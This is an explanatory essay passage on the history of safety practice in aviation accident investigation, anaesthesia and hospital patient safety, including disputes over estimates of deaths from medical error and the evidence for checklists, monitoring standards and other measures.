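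In 1947, the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones reported on 460 accounts they had collected of pilots operating the wrong control, forgetting one or being unable to reach one. They wrote that pilots' errors were usually treated as a problem of selection and training. They instead assumed that the design and position of cockpit equipment directly caused many accidents. According to Walsh, they concluded that practically all pilots sometimes made such errors, whatever their experience or skill, and that better designed and better placed controls could substantially reduce accidents.

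A companion study, the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), covered 270 errors in reading instruments. The most common single error, with 36 cases, was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet. Pilots had to combine the readings of several pointers to get the altitude. In another 47 cases, pilots read an instrument backwards, for instance by mistaking which way the aircraft was banking, so their corrections made matters worse. Fitts and Jones found such errors at every level of experience and thought that proper design should eliminate most of them, but said designers could not do this until psychologists had done a great deal more research.

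Neither study could show how often the errors happened in flight, because both relied on accounts that pilots chose to give. Neither tested new instruments against old ones. Their strength was that most of the errors they covered had never been investigated as accidents. Pilots in the instrument study gave their accounts anonymously, and many described their own mistakes, which was closer to open reporting than anything in the 1928 form.

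The older theory persisted outside the laboratory. One newspaper reported on an air force study under the headline *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*. The study had found that all pilots make mistakes, and half of the errors in it consisted of operating the wrong control.

### Selling aviation to the public

By 1930, American aviation had a respectable set of safety practices: licences, inspections, investigators and a standard accident form. But judging by what the Aeronautics Branch did with its findings, there was not much of a safety culture.

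In 1926 Congress told the Department of Commerce to "investigate, record, and make public the causes of accidents". According to Randy Johnson's *The "Rock"* (2000), MacCracken at first released detailed reports, but after pilots, manufacturers and airlines protested, the branch switched to publishing statistics twice a year, with a percentage for each type of cause. Clarence Young, then the branch's director, wrote in 1928 that this method would "show the exact cause of accidents". At the time, the NACA committee, which included people from his own branch, was calling part of the same exercise arbitrary.

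Officials had serious reasons for secrecy. MacCracken argued that witnesses would give frank opinions only in confidence, and that investigators who had to defend their findings in public would fall back on giving the cause as "unknown". The law did not stop lawyers from using accident reports in lawsuits. Senator Bingham described a fatal crash that baffled the inspector until a friend of the dead pilot admitted, in confidence, that the two had been drinking before the flight. The branch still learned from some crashes despite the secrecy. After a crash in New Mexico in September 1929, it had the airline's route changed, and after another in California it required pilots of passenger aircraft to land if the weather forced them below 500 feet.

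The need for frank witnesses is a reason to protect their testimony, but the branch also withheld its conclusions. The secretary of commerce conceded to a Senate committee that he had told an airline the causes of its accident, and a senator asked why he had not told the families of the dead. In January 1930, an aircraft crashed near an airfield and burned, killing everyone on board. The company's employees destroyed the wreckage as soon as the bodies were out, with permission from a federal inspection supervisor. "We are trying to sell aviation to the public," he explained, adding that a wreck left for people to stare at had a bad effect.

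The branch gave up the policy after the death of Knute Rockne, the football coach at the University of Notre Dame. On 31 March 1931, the Fokker airliner carrying him lost a wing over Kansas and crashed, killing all eight people on board. The public wanted an explanation, and the branch published a preliminary one on 3 April. It said that ice had come off a propeller hub and broken a blade, and that the vibration had torn off the wing. Investigators had inferred this because they dug out the engine and could not find the propeller. Five days later, they announced that the propeller had been in the ground beneath the engine. They now said that ice had disabled the pilot's instruments in cloud, and that the aircraft had gone into a dive and lost its wing when the pilot pulled out too sharply. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Accident Investigation*, the branch finally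 blamed a flaw in the aircraft's design and banned the model from carrying passengers until the maker corrected it.

The first two explanations embarrassed the branch, but they also show how secrecy had made errors harder to catch. The mistake about the propeller lasted less than a week in public, whereas in a half-yearly table it might have survived as a fraction of a percentage under "power plant".

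In June 1934, Congress gave the department the power to compel witnesses to testify and required it to publish its findings, but barred the use of those findings as evidence in lawsuits. Each side got part of what it wanted without conceding its view on whether investigations existed mainly to promote aviation or to hold airlines to account.

### Investigators who judged their own rules

Publication did not settle who should investigate crashes. In 1935, another Transcontinental and Western Air airliner crashed, killing Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Bureau of Air Commerce, formerly the Aeronautics Branch, put most of the blame on the airline. A separate congressional investigation pointed to problems with the bureau's own procedures and navigation aids.

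The bureau investigated crashes, but it also wrote the safety rules, maintained the navigation aids and promoted the industry, so a candid report might have embarrassed it in any of these roles. Congress concluded that the bureau was reluctant to admit that its rules and procedures might have contributed to accidents, and that it worked too closely with airlines and manufacturers to be objective. The bureau's investigators were in much the same position as the NASA safety staff who worked under the managers they were supposed to check.

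In the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, Congress created a Civil Aeronautics Authority and, within it, a three-member Air Safety Board to investigate accidents and recommend ways to prevent them. The board was meant to work free from pressure by industry or government. Two years later, President Franklin Roosevelt reorganised the authority and gave accident investigation to a Civil Aeronautics Board that also made the safety rules. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, American accident investigators did not become completely independent until 1974.

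Woolard seems to go too far in arguing that separating investigators from regulators was the necessary precondition for lasting improvement in airline safety. The Cutting case shows why separation would help, since a bureau is unlikely to fix a navigation aid if it will not admit the aid was at fault. But the accident record was apparently improving by 1932, when the same officials still promoted, regulated and investigated the industry, and Chapanis's levers came from a military laboratory that had nothing to do with the division of civil powers.

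### What people had agreed, and when

| Date | Existence | Mechanism | Likelihood | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1912, Parke's spin | Agreed | Mistaken for a side-slip | Not measured | The accepted one was wrong, and few pilots knew the better one |
| 1926, Air Commerce Act | Agreed | Open | Plainly high, but records were not comparable | Agreed on licences, inspections and beacons |
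| 1928, NACA form | Agreed | Shared categories without an agreed theory | A common count begins | Clear for spins, unclear for pilot error in general |
| 1931–34, Rockne crash and new law | Agreed | Three official explanations of one crash | Counted twice a year | Publication, after five years of dispute |
| 1938, Civil Aeronautics Act | Agreed | Disputed where the government's own rules and aids might be at fault | Counted | Independent investigation, soon reversed |
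| 1947, Fitts and Jones | Agreed | Moving from the pilot's failings towards cockpit design | Crashes counted, everyday errors not | Distinct levers, with better instruments awaiting research |

Nobody disputed that planes crashed, and anyone with the records could estimate the likelihood of a crash by counting. People disagreed about what caused crashes and what to do about them, and here frequent crashes helped because they provided evidence. Downer credits the later safety of airlines to a long commitment to learning from failure, and there were many failures to learn from in these decades. If an official blamed the wrong part, or a pilot steered the wrong way out of a spin, the next accident could show that the belief behind the action was false.

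## How did medicine begin a safety movement while disputing how many patients errors kill?

Doctors have never agreed on how to count deaths from medical error, whereas anyone with the records could count crashed airliners. Most patients who die in hospital were already ill, and two doctors reading the same notes can disagree about whether the disease or the treatment killed them. Anaesthetists started a safety movement in medicine anyway. They could see the harm more clearly than most of their colleagues, because an anaesthetic does not treat any disease, and it is hard to blame illness when a healthy person never wakes up from a minor operation.

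### The trouble with curare

Curare, a South American arrow poison, paralyses muscles. Anaesthetists took it up in the 1940s because it relaxed patients' muscles for surgery without very deep anaesthesia. It also weakens the muscles patients need for breathing.

Beecher and Todd (1954), in *A study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery*, reviewed 7,977 deaths among 599,548 patients anaesthetised at ten university hospitals between 1948 and 1952. They attributed about 384 of the deaths to the anaesthetic, or one for every 1,560 patients. By their reckoning, anaesthesia killed 2.4 times as many people in 1952 as polio did. De Boer and Carlos (2018), in *New Drug Developments for Neuromuscular Blockade and Reversal*, recount that the death rate was six times higher when anaesthetists used muscle relaxants, such as curare, and that respiratory failure caused 63 per cent of the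 deaths. Beecher and Todd suspected that the drugs were themselves toxic.

The finding caused an uproar. According to Cullen (1964), in *Halothane*, anaesthetists and surgeons banned muscle relaxants for a time, but the inconvenience to surgeons may have hastened a rethink. Critics pointed out that many other factors could have contributed to the deaths of patients given relaxants. In a later series of 33,224 patients, none of the 16,000 who were physically fit died of the anaesthesia, whether they had a spinal anaesthetic or a general one with relaxants. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that relaxants are inherently toxic.

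Cullen thought the reaction was excessive, but he had no doubt that anaesthetists had been misusing relaxants and that patients were safer afterwards because doctors used the drugs better. Beecher and Todd were probably wrong about the mechanism, yet their warning improved practice because suspicion of curare only made doctors more careful with it. The pilots who steered into a spin were less lucky, because their mistaken theory led them to do the wrong thing.

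### Near misses at one hospital

Jeffrey Cooper, a bioengineer at Massachusetts General Hospital, studied near misses as well as injuries. *The APSF at 25 Pioneering Success in Safety, But Challenges Remain* (Eichhorn, 2010) reports that he adapted his method from research on aviation accidents. In 47 interviews at one teaching hospital, his team asked senior and trainee anaesthetists about preventable incidents of either kind, collecting 359 and publishing the results in 1978. Human error accounted for 82 per cent of the incidents and outright equipment failure for 14 per cent. The incidents included breathing hoses coming loose, accidental changes to the gas flow and syringe mix-ups.

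The 82 per cent is easy to misread because the team counted an incident only if an anaesthetist had clearly departed from accepted practice or a device had stopped working properly. They left out doubtful cases, and a patient's unforeseeable reaction to a drug could not appear in the figures. The team could not estimate how often errors happened, because nobody knew what fraction of them people remembered. They found that badly designed equipment contributed to many of the human errors, much as Chapanis had found with the levers in the B-17.

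Cooper, Newbower and Kitz (1984), in *An analysis of major errors and equipment failures in anesthesia management*, extended the work to 139 interviews and more than 1,000 incidents. They suggested that classifying incidents by what could have prevented them might help. This was more practical than dividing up blame because each category came with a remedy.

### Standards without data

In April 1982, the television network ABC told viewers that 6,000 American patients would die or suffer brain damage that year because of anaesthesia. Ellison Pierce, an anaesthetist at a Harvard hospital, had been collecting material on anaesthetic accidents since 1962 and was about to become president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA). In *Looking Back*, he called the programme a watershed (Pierce, 2007). He had the ASA set up a patient safety committee, and in October 1984 he, Jeffrey Cooper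 and Richard Kitz brought about 50 specialists to Boston for a symposium on preventable deaths and injuries.

Participants at the 1984 symposium argued loudly, above all about monitoring equipment. *1984 Symposium Launched APSF Idea* (Pierce, 2002) reprints part of the minutes, which record "little agreement" on which monitors mattered most, because nobody had measured what any of them contributed. A monitor might even do harm if it failed, gave false readings or made the anaesthetist less vigilant. Participants often could not show whether anaesthesia had caused a bad outcome. They readily agreed that the legal consequences of setting a minimum standard without data were a concern.

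Harvard's anaesthesia department set a monitoring standard anyway, less than six months later. APSF's *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring??* dates its adoption to 25 March 1985. The university's malpractice insurer had been asking, with good reason, whether major accidents were preventable. *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020) reports that anaesthetists made up 3 per cent of the faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12 per cent of malpractice payouts. A committee under John Eichhorn reviewed past claims and incidents and concluded that more careful monitoring would have prevented many of them.

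The rules required an anaesthetist to stay with the patient throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, keep a heart trace on display, and continuously monitor breathing and circulation. Each machine needed an oxygen analyser, and each ventilator needed an alarm that sounded if the hose came off. The committee did not have to settle which mistakes were most common, because the same precautions covered several of them. A loose hose, a breathing tube in the gullet and an interrupted oxygen supply all starve the patient of oxygen, and a watchful anaesthetist has a chance of noticing before the brain is damaged.

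*Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) reports that the department expected resistance and met none. A 1987 summary under the same title, by Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, attributes this partly to good communication with the people who would have to follow the rules. Many anaesthetists were also already doing most of what the rules required. The ASA passed similar national standards in October 1986. Its committee only "encouraged" the use of the pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen through the skin, because not every hospital had one yet. The committee made it compulsory in 1989.

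Insurers could support the standards because they wanted smaller payouts, anaesthetists because they wanted lower premiums, and Pierce because he wanted fewer deaths. *The Evolution of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Movement in America* (2021) describes the situation as a dual crisis of safety and malpractice insurance. The ASA also made the rules hard to ignore by calling them standards of care, since a doctor who wilfully broke one and injured a patient would almost certainly lose in court.

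The rules were mainly about conduct. Eichhorn recalls the stereotype of an anaesthetist who glanced around every five minutes, wrote down the readings and went back to a crossword. He says that even in the 1980s some anaesthetists left the room while a ventilator kept the patient breathing. He believes the specialty has since developed a safety culture. That would fit Reason's view that people who change what they do eventually change what they believe, but Eichhorn is not a neutral witness, because he helped write both sets of standards.

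Pierce's other project was the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), which a small group agreed to create at the end of the Boston symposium. It started in October 1985 with money from the ASA and from equipment makers, who had a commercial interest in more monitoring. Its board included nurses, insurers, regulators and manufacturers as well as doctors. The directors did not agree about monitoring either. They discussed standards that December without reaching a resolution, and the first newsletter carried a long article questioning whether there was any such thing as minimal monitoring. They decided to leave standards to others and fund research and education.

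### How to get to 98,000

Outside anaesthesia, the movement grew up around an estimate of deaths from error. In late 1999, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, released a report estimating that errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals. The report, published as *To Err is Human* (2000), compared this with 43,458 deaths in motor accidents and 16,516 from AIDS.

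The committee had no new data. The upper figure came from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, in which doctors reviewed the records of more than 30,000 patients from 51 New York hospitals in 1984, looking for adverse events, or injuries caused by treatment rather than disease. According to the Institute of Medicine, they found adverse events in 3.7 per cent of hospital stays. Of these events, 13.6 per cent ended in death, and 58 per cent were preventable. Multiplying the national number of admissions by these three percentages gives the upper figure.

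| Step | Input | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American hospital admissions in 1997 | 33.6 million | 33,600,000 |
| Share with an adverse event | 3.7% | About 1,243,000 |
| Share of those events that were fatal | 13.6% | About 169,000 |
| Share judged preventable | 58% | About 98,000 |

This treats New York in 1984 as typical of the whole country 13 years later. It also assumes that fatal events were as likely to be preventable as minor ones.

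The lower figure, 44,000 deaths, is harder to reproduce. It came from a study of 15,000 patients in Colorado and Utah in 1992, in which 2.9 per cent of patients had an adverse event, 6.6 per cent of the events were fatal and 53 per cent were preventable. The same multiplication gives about 34,000 deaths. To reach 44,000, about 8.5 per cent of the preventable events would have to be fatal. That is plausible, since about one in 11 of the events that reviewers attributed to negligence was fatal. But in New York one in four negligent events was fatal, so a similar adjustment there would push the upper figure above 98,000.

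The two figures differ mostly because adverse events were twice as likely to kill patients in New York. The committee suggested that medicine had changed between 1984 and 1992, or that the states had different patients and health systems, but it did not know which explanation was right.

### Would the patient have lived?

In a 2000 article, *Deaths due to medical errors are exaggerated in Institute of Medicine report*, Clement McDonald and two colleagues at the Regenstrief Institute in Indiana argued that neither study had been designed to establish causes. If a man with advanced heart failure receives the wrong dose of a drug and dies two days later, his chart shows an error and a death, but he might have died that week anyway. To calculate how many deaths the errors had added, researchers would need to know how many equally sick patients died without an error. The Harvard team had written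 only that patients died "at least in part" because of adverse events.

Lucian Leape, a surgeon who had worked on the Harvard study and helped write the 1999 report, replied in the same journal that the figures were not exaggerated. He argued that the reviewers had tried to separate injuries caused by treatment from the effects of disease, and that they could find only recorded errors. There was good evidence for the second point. At one hospital the Institute of Medicine cited, staff had reported only three of 54 cases in which a drug had injured a patient. Open reporting, a marker of a safety culture, was evidently weak, which made any count from records too low.

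Both sides could be right, because records can miss many injuries while reviewers overestimate how many of the deaths they find were avoidable. Troyen Brennan, who had led the Harvard study, wrote in 2000 that the doctors reviewing the records had not judged whether errors caused the injuries, and that there was no evidence anyone could judge this reliably. His objection undermines the 58 per cent figure in the calculation, and therefore the claim that the deaths were preventable.

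In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tested how reliable the judgements were. They had 14 trained internists review 111 deaths at seven hospitals for military veterans, for a total of 383 reviews. The reviewers rated 22.7 per cent of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6 per cent as probably or definitely so, much as in earlier studies. But they rarely agreed on which deaths these were. The reliability of two reviewers' combined ratings was 0.34, where 1 is perfect consistency. When one reviewer thought a death probably or definitely preventable, a second reviewer had a 16 per cent chance of agreeing and an 18 per cent chance of rating it definitely not preventable.

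Disagreement of this kind can inflate a count. In a hypothetical set of 100 deaths, one doctor in ten would blame an error for any given death. If a single doctor reviews each death, about ten will be recorded as preventable, although most doctors would disagree in each case.

Hayward and Hofer also asked how long the patients would otherwise have lived. After adjusting for the erratic ratings, they estimated that only 0.5 per cent of those who died would have survived three months in good mental condition with the best care. That is about one patient in every 10,000 admissions, or about 3,400 a year at the 1997 level of 33.6 million admissions. Seven veterans' hospitals are a weak basis for a national figure, and an error that shortens a dying patient's life by a month still does harm. Hayward and Hofer accepted this and called errors a major concern whatever the patient's life expectancy.

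Later researchers continued to disagree. The toxicologist John James (2013) combined four studies that had searched records for signs of injury, such as the use of an antidote. Martin Makary and Michael Daniel (2016) averaged published rates of lethal error and claimed that medical error was the third leading cause of death in the United States. Benjamin Rodwin and colleagues (2020) instead used studies that started with hospital deaths and assessed how many were preventable. David Newman-Toker and colleagues (2023) counted only misdiagnosis, but included clinics as well as hospitals.

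| Estimate | American deaths a year | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institute of Medicine (1999) | 44,000 to 98,000 | Preventable adverse events in hospital |
| Hayward and Hofer (2001), scaled up | About 3,400 | Patients who would have lived three months in good mental condition |
| James (2013) | 210,000 to over 400,000 | Preventable harm in hospital, with an allowance for errors missing from records |
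| Makary and Daniel (2016) | About 251,000 | Medical error in hospital |
| Rodwin and colleagues (2020) | About 22,000 | Hospital deaths that reviewers judged preventable |
| Newman-Toker and colleagues (2023) | About 371,000 | Deaths associated with misdiagnosis in any setting |

The highest of these estimates is over a hundred times the lowest, though they do not all measure the same thing. More record reviews of the usual size will not settle how many patients errors kill. In 2023, David Bates and colleagues reported on 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals. Reviewers found seven deaths from adverse events and judged one of them preventable. At the 1997 number of admissions, that rate would mean about 12,000 preventable deaths a year, but with only one case, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 300 to 67,000.

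### Why the movement grew anyway

One explanation is that everyone accepted that the harm was real. McDonald's group disputed the number of deaths, not that errors killed people, and even 3,400 deaths a year would be more than half the number of Americans who died of workplace injuries. Whether a cheap remedy is worth adopting hardly depends on which estimate is right.

But doctors had conceded as much for decades and done little. In *The Silence*, Michael Millenson (2003), a journalist turned consultant, describes how California's hospitals and doctors, alarmed by malpractice awards, hired the physician and lawyer Don Harper Mills to investigate. Mills examined some 21,000 charts from 23 hospitals and calculated that treatment had caused 13,600 deaths in the state's hospitals in 1974. About 10,200 of those patients would otherwise have lived at least another year. Millenson extrapolated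 from Mills's findings to some 120,000 deaths a year nationwide. Mills called the rate of injury "remarkably low" given the benefits of modern medicine. There was no outcry, and the response to the Harvard findings of 1991 was much the same.

Millenson's running total of up to 2.5 million deaths between 1978 and 1999 is too precise for such uncertain inputs, and he treats deaths caused by treatment as preventable, which Mills had not shown. His historical account is more persuasive. Doctors could accept that treatment killed people and regard this as an unavoidable part of medicine. The missing agreement was about remedy, because doctors had not accepted that they could prevent many of the deaths.

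The second explanation is that reformers found a way to discuss errors without accusing anyone. According to Schiff and Shojania's *Looking back on the history of patient safety* (2022), the movement's most important early insight was that errors come largely from "bad systems, not bad people". A nurse may pick up the wrong vial because two look alike, and dismissing the nurse leaves both vials on the shelf. The 1999 committee argued that blaming one person does little to stop the next from making the same mistake. Attributing errors to systems made it easier for doctors to admit them and suggested remedies.

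Yet doctors did not accept the idea at first. Leape set it out in 1994 in the journal of the American Medical Association (AMA), whose editor put the article in a Christmas issue in the hope that reporters would miss it. Reporters noticed it, and AMA members sent hate mail, including an accusation that the editor had sided with the lawyers. The AMA, which had called errors "isolated", later endorsed systems change, and in 1996 it helped found a National Patient Safety Foundation modelled on the anaesthetists' one. Millenson thought the switch came suspiciously easily, and that talk of systems let doctors and hospital leaders avoid responsibility for refusing to adopt better systems.

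Blame did not disappear either. Eichhorn (2025) recalls in *The Anesthesia Patient Foundation at 40 Years* that the APSF objected that the 1999 report put too much emphasis on finding and removing "unsafe providers". More than twenty years later, Schiff and Shojania still listed fear and blame among the obstacles to safer care.

Millenson attributes the movement to outside pressure. In the 1980s, a consumer group proposed that surgeons sign the body part they were about to operate on, and surgeons ridiculed the idea. Its benefit was clear without a theory or a national estimate. But the profession took it up only after a Florida surgeon amputated a patient's wrong foot in 1995 and the case made national news, and in 2002 between 20 and 40 per cent of surgeons were still resisting. Millenson likewise says that anaesthetists acted only after the television exposé. This is a little unfair to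 Jeffrey Cooper, who had published four years before the broadcast, and to Pierce with his files. Still, they got standards and a foundation only once the public and the insurers were paying attention.

Medicine probably acted when it did because of pressure, and the systems idea helps explain the steps it took. The 98,000 figure added to the pressure. Within a year of the report, members of Congress had introduced a bill to make hospitals report errors, and state legislatures had begun passing their own laws. A smaller or more cautious estimate might not have had that effect.

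The uncertainty later made progress hard to measure. The committee wrote that it would be irresponsible to expect less than a 50 per cent reduction in errors over five years, but it also acknowledged that nobody had a complete picture of how often errors happened, so there was no reliable starting figure.

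## Did hospital safety practices adopted without proof reduce harm?

After 1999, hospitals had many possible ways to make patients safer but little research showing which ones worked. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) asked a team of researchers in California to review them, and in 2001 the team graded about 80 practices by the strength of the evidence. It rated the use of beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, in some surgical patients among the highest. Computerised prescribing, which many reformers wanted in every hospital, ranked low. According to AHRQ's *Making Health Care Safer II* (2013), such rankings made people question whether the rules of evidence-based medicine suited safety.

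### Sense or proof

The two sides set out their cases in the medical journal JAMA in July 2002. Lucian Leape, the paediatrician Donald Berwick and David Bates thought the California team had applied the wrong test. They argued that airlines and anaesthetists had become much safer by making many sensible changes without running a trial of each one. Some precautions hardly need a trial, such as taking concentrated potassium chloride off ward shelves, because it can stop a patient's heart if a nurse mistakes it for something milder. Patients are also injured while hospitals wait for proof. In 2013 AHRQ accepted part of this argument, acknowledging that trials are often impossible for practices that reorganise a whole hospital or guard against very rare events.

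In *AHRQ Responds*, Kaveh Shojania, Wachter and McDonald (2002), who had edited the 2001 report, replied that plausible ideas in medicine often fail and sometimes do harm, and that a hospital that spends millions on one of them cannot spend the money on something better. They gave two examples. In the main trial of computerised prescribing, which Bates had led and Leape had worked on, the software reduced medication errors, but the fall in injuries was small enough to be due to chance. Shortening trainee doctors' hours should reduce fatigue, but it also increases handovers between doctors, which create new chances for mistakes. They thought the decision depended on whether it was worse to risk adopting a useless or harmful practice or to risk missing a good one.

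Later research gave both sides reason for caution. A 2005 study found that the death rate among children transferred to a Pittsburgh children's hospital rose from 2.8 to 6.6 per cent after it introduced computerised prescribing. The study only compared deaths before and after the change, and another children's hospital later reported a fall. Beta-blockers, which had some of the best evidence of any practice in 2001, had a much firmer test in the POISE trial of 2008, which randomly assigned 8,351 surgical patients to a beta-blocker or a placebo. The drug prevented heart attacks, but 3.1 per cent of the patients who took it died, compared with 2.3 per cent of the others, so the practice may have been killing people, at least at the doses in the trial.

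The evidence on beta-blockers supports Shojania's side more than it undermines their position, because they had declined to call the drugs a standard of care and had asked for more research. No surgeon could have noticed eight extra deaths in every thousand patients, most of whom were already at risk of heart trouble.

### Twenty thousand patients and an oximeter

American anaesthetists made the pulse oximeter compulsory in 1989, although no trial had shown that it saved lives. In *Randomized evaluation of pulse oximetry in 20,802 patients*, Moller, Pedersen and colleagues (1993) noted that the device was already widely used, with few data showing that it helped patients. They randomly assigned surgical patients in Denmark to be monitored with or without an oximeter during the operation and in the recovery room.

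Staff diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often in patients monitored with an oximeter as in those without one, and gave them more oxygen in response. Signs that the heart was short of blood appeared in 12 patients in the oximeter group, compared with 26 in the other group. But 10 per cent of the oximeter group had complications after surgery, against 9.4 per cent of the others, and equal numbers died in hospital. Still, 80 per cent of the anaesthetists said they felt more secure with the device.

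The trial was large, but not large enough to show whether oximeters prevent deaths from anaesthesia. If anaesthesia kills one patient in 10,000, each half of the trial would have had about one such death. Researchers would need more than 900,000 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of that rate. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* makes the same point about all the randomised trials, and cites a review in which oximetry reduced episodes of low oxygen by 33 to 67 per cent.

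The oximeter trials found no reduction in complications, although they were large enough to show one, according to Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Cochrane adds that the hospitals were in rich countries with good anaesthetic care, and that an oximeter may help more where care is worse.

Leape's side could therefore argue that a trial was the wrong way to study such a rare event, and Shojania's side could argue that anaesthetists had bought the machines without proof that they helped. But anaesthetists did not disagree about the hazard. They lacked proof that the oximeter added much to a watchful anaesthetist's care, and a cheap, harmless device could stay in use without it.

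### Michigan and its English copy

Doctors often give intensive care patients drugs and fluids through a central venous catheter, a thin tube that ends near the heart. Bacteria can travel along the tube into the blood and cause an infection. Around 1999, people thought these infections could not be prevented, according to *Are We Safer Today?*, a review for AHRQ by Bates, Lee and Mossburg (2025).

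A project in Michigan asked 103 intensive care units to follow five rules for using catheters. Doctors had to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, cover themselves and the patient with sterile barriers, choose a vein under the collarbone where possible, and remove unneeded catheters. A nurse watched each insertion with a checklist and could stop a doctor who skipped a step. The median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months, and the mean rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 over 18 months.

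Shojania and Thomas, in *Trends in adverse events over time*, called this a landmark but noted that the project had no control group and lost about 40 per cent of its potential data. The count also depended on how often doctors ordered blood cultures, since a unit that tests less finds fewer infections. Later studies were mostly reassuring. In a randomised trial outside Michigan, hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend. Hospital deaths also fell more in Michigan than in the surrounding region, though deaths within 30 days did not.

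Michigan succeeded with practices that already had evidence behind them, so it is not a case of acting without proof. Earlier trials had shown that full sterile barriers greatly reduced these infections, and an AHRQ summary in 2002 recommended both the barriers and chlorhexidine. Doctors knew how the infections arose and what prevented them. The unsolved problem was getting tired, busy staff to take every step every time.

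Researchers worked out only afterwards how the project might have solved the problem. Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Michigan*, proposed that units had joined because others were joining, and had then held one another to the project's standards in frequent calls and meetings. The organisers told staff about Josie King, an 18-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. Comparisons of infection rates showed staff that other units were doing better. Doctors complained about being supervised by nurses, so the organisers invited nurses to telephone them if a doctor refused to follow the rules. No nurse needed to call, but some threatened to, and the threat was very effective.

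On this account, the checklist worked partly as a ritual. It marked the insertion as a serious event, gave the nurse a recognised part in it and made any lapse visible to everyone in the room. Dixon-Woods and her co-authors warned that hospitals that copied the form without this authority would get "cargo cult quality improvement", after Feynman's story of islanders who built imitation runways and waited for planes. The explanation is persuasive, but it relied on the memories of the project's leaders, two of whom were co-authors, and nobody had observed the units at work. It was also written after the project had succeeded, so its fit with that success is weak evidence for it.

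From 2009 to 2011, more than 200 intensive care units in England took part in a programme called Matching Michigan. Among the adult units, infections fell from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter days in the first group to 1.48 overall, close to Michigan's final figure. But the units joined in stages, and each new group started at about the rate the previous one had reached, so hospitals still waiting to join had been improving just as fast. Infections that patients picked up before reaching intensive care also fell, although the programme did nothing about those.

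*Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) draws on about 910 hours of observation in 19 units, 17 of them in the programme. Staff credited the programme with transforming one unit and reinforcing good practice in five. In the other 11 it made little difference. Staff in only eight of the 17 understood that the checklist was for use during an insertion, and only two units consistently used it that way. Yet the observers found consistently good hand washing and routine use of chlorhexidine. The government had been promoting these measures since 2007, and many staff thought they had already solved the problem.

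English hospitals reduced infections through government targets, inspections and years of gradual change, which many staff resented. They evidently did not need Michigan's meetings, stories or checklist. The physical precautions were common to both places and probably accounted for most of the reduction. The social theory may well explain how Michigan got people to take those precautions, but other methods also worked.

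### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist was a broader intervention, with 19 items that a team goes through before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Some items are specific, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics, while others are meant to change how the team behaves. In an interview with PSNet, AHRQ's patient-safety website, Leape explained that team members introduce themselves by name so that everyone feels personally accountable. In his 25 years as a surgeon, it had never occurred to him that anyone else was responsible for avoiding surgery on the wrong side.

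In 2009, Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported on the surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals, from Seattle to a rural town in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients before its introduction with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and complications from 11 to 7 per cent. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to the declines.

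David Urbach and colleagues reported a less encouraging result in 2014. Ontario had required hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists, and they reported very high compliance. The researchers compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with a similar number in the three months after. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a fifth fewer deaths to slightly more, but not with the halving that the 2009 study suggested.

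Leape replied that this was probably because teams had not really used the checklist. A team can tick the box for antibiotics without giving them. Shojania and Thomas, from the other side of the 2002 argument, also thought that poor implementation was probably common. They are likely to be right, given what the observers saw in England. But if researchers blame every failure on improper use, no result could count against the checklist. To avoid this, researchers would have to observe what teams do before learning how the patients fared.

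Ontario's hospitals were also safer to begin with, so there was less to gain. And the checklist combined so many things that neither study could show which of them mattered. Shojania and Thomas cite a large study of a related approach that did better, in which surgical teams trained together and deaths fell substantially. Hospitals prepared for months and closed their operating theatres so that staff could attend. Few other hospitals had copied it in such an intensive form by 2013, understandably, since a checklist is much cheaper.

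### Are patients safer?

In 2005, Leape and Berwick wrote in *Five Years After To Err Is Human* that progress had been slow, though many more organisations were working on safety. Four later sets of figures show how hard progress has been to measure.

| Place and period | Sample | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands, 2004 and 2008 | 20 hospitals in 2008 | Patients with an injury from treatment rose from 4.1% to 6.2%, with no change in preventable injuries |
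| North Carolina, 2002 to 2007 | 2,341 admissions at 10 hospitals | About 25 harms per 100 admissions, with no significant change |
| United States, 2010 to 2019 | 244,542 patients at 3,156 hospitals | Falls of 31% to 39% in four groups of patients |
| Massachusetts, 2018 | 2,809 admissions at 11 hospitals | 23.6% of admissions had an injury from treatment, and 22.7% of the injuries were preventable |

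The North Carolina result, which Christopher Landrigan and colleagues published in 2010, was a blow to reformers because the state's hospitals had been unusually active on safety. The Health Care Blog's *Could It Be That Patients Aren't Any Safer?* (2010) included a reply from a doctor who suspected, but could not prove, that progress had sped up since the study ended.

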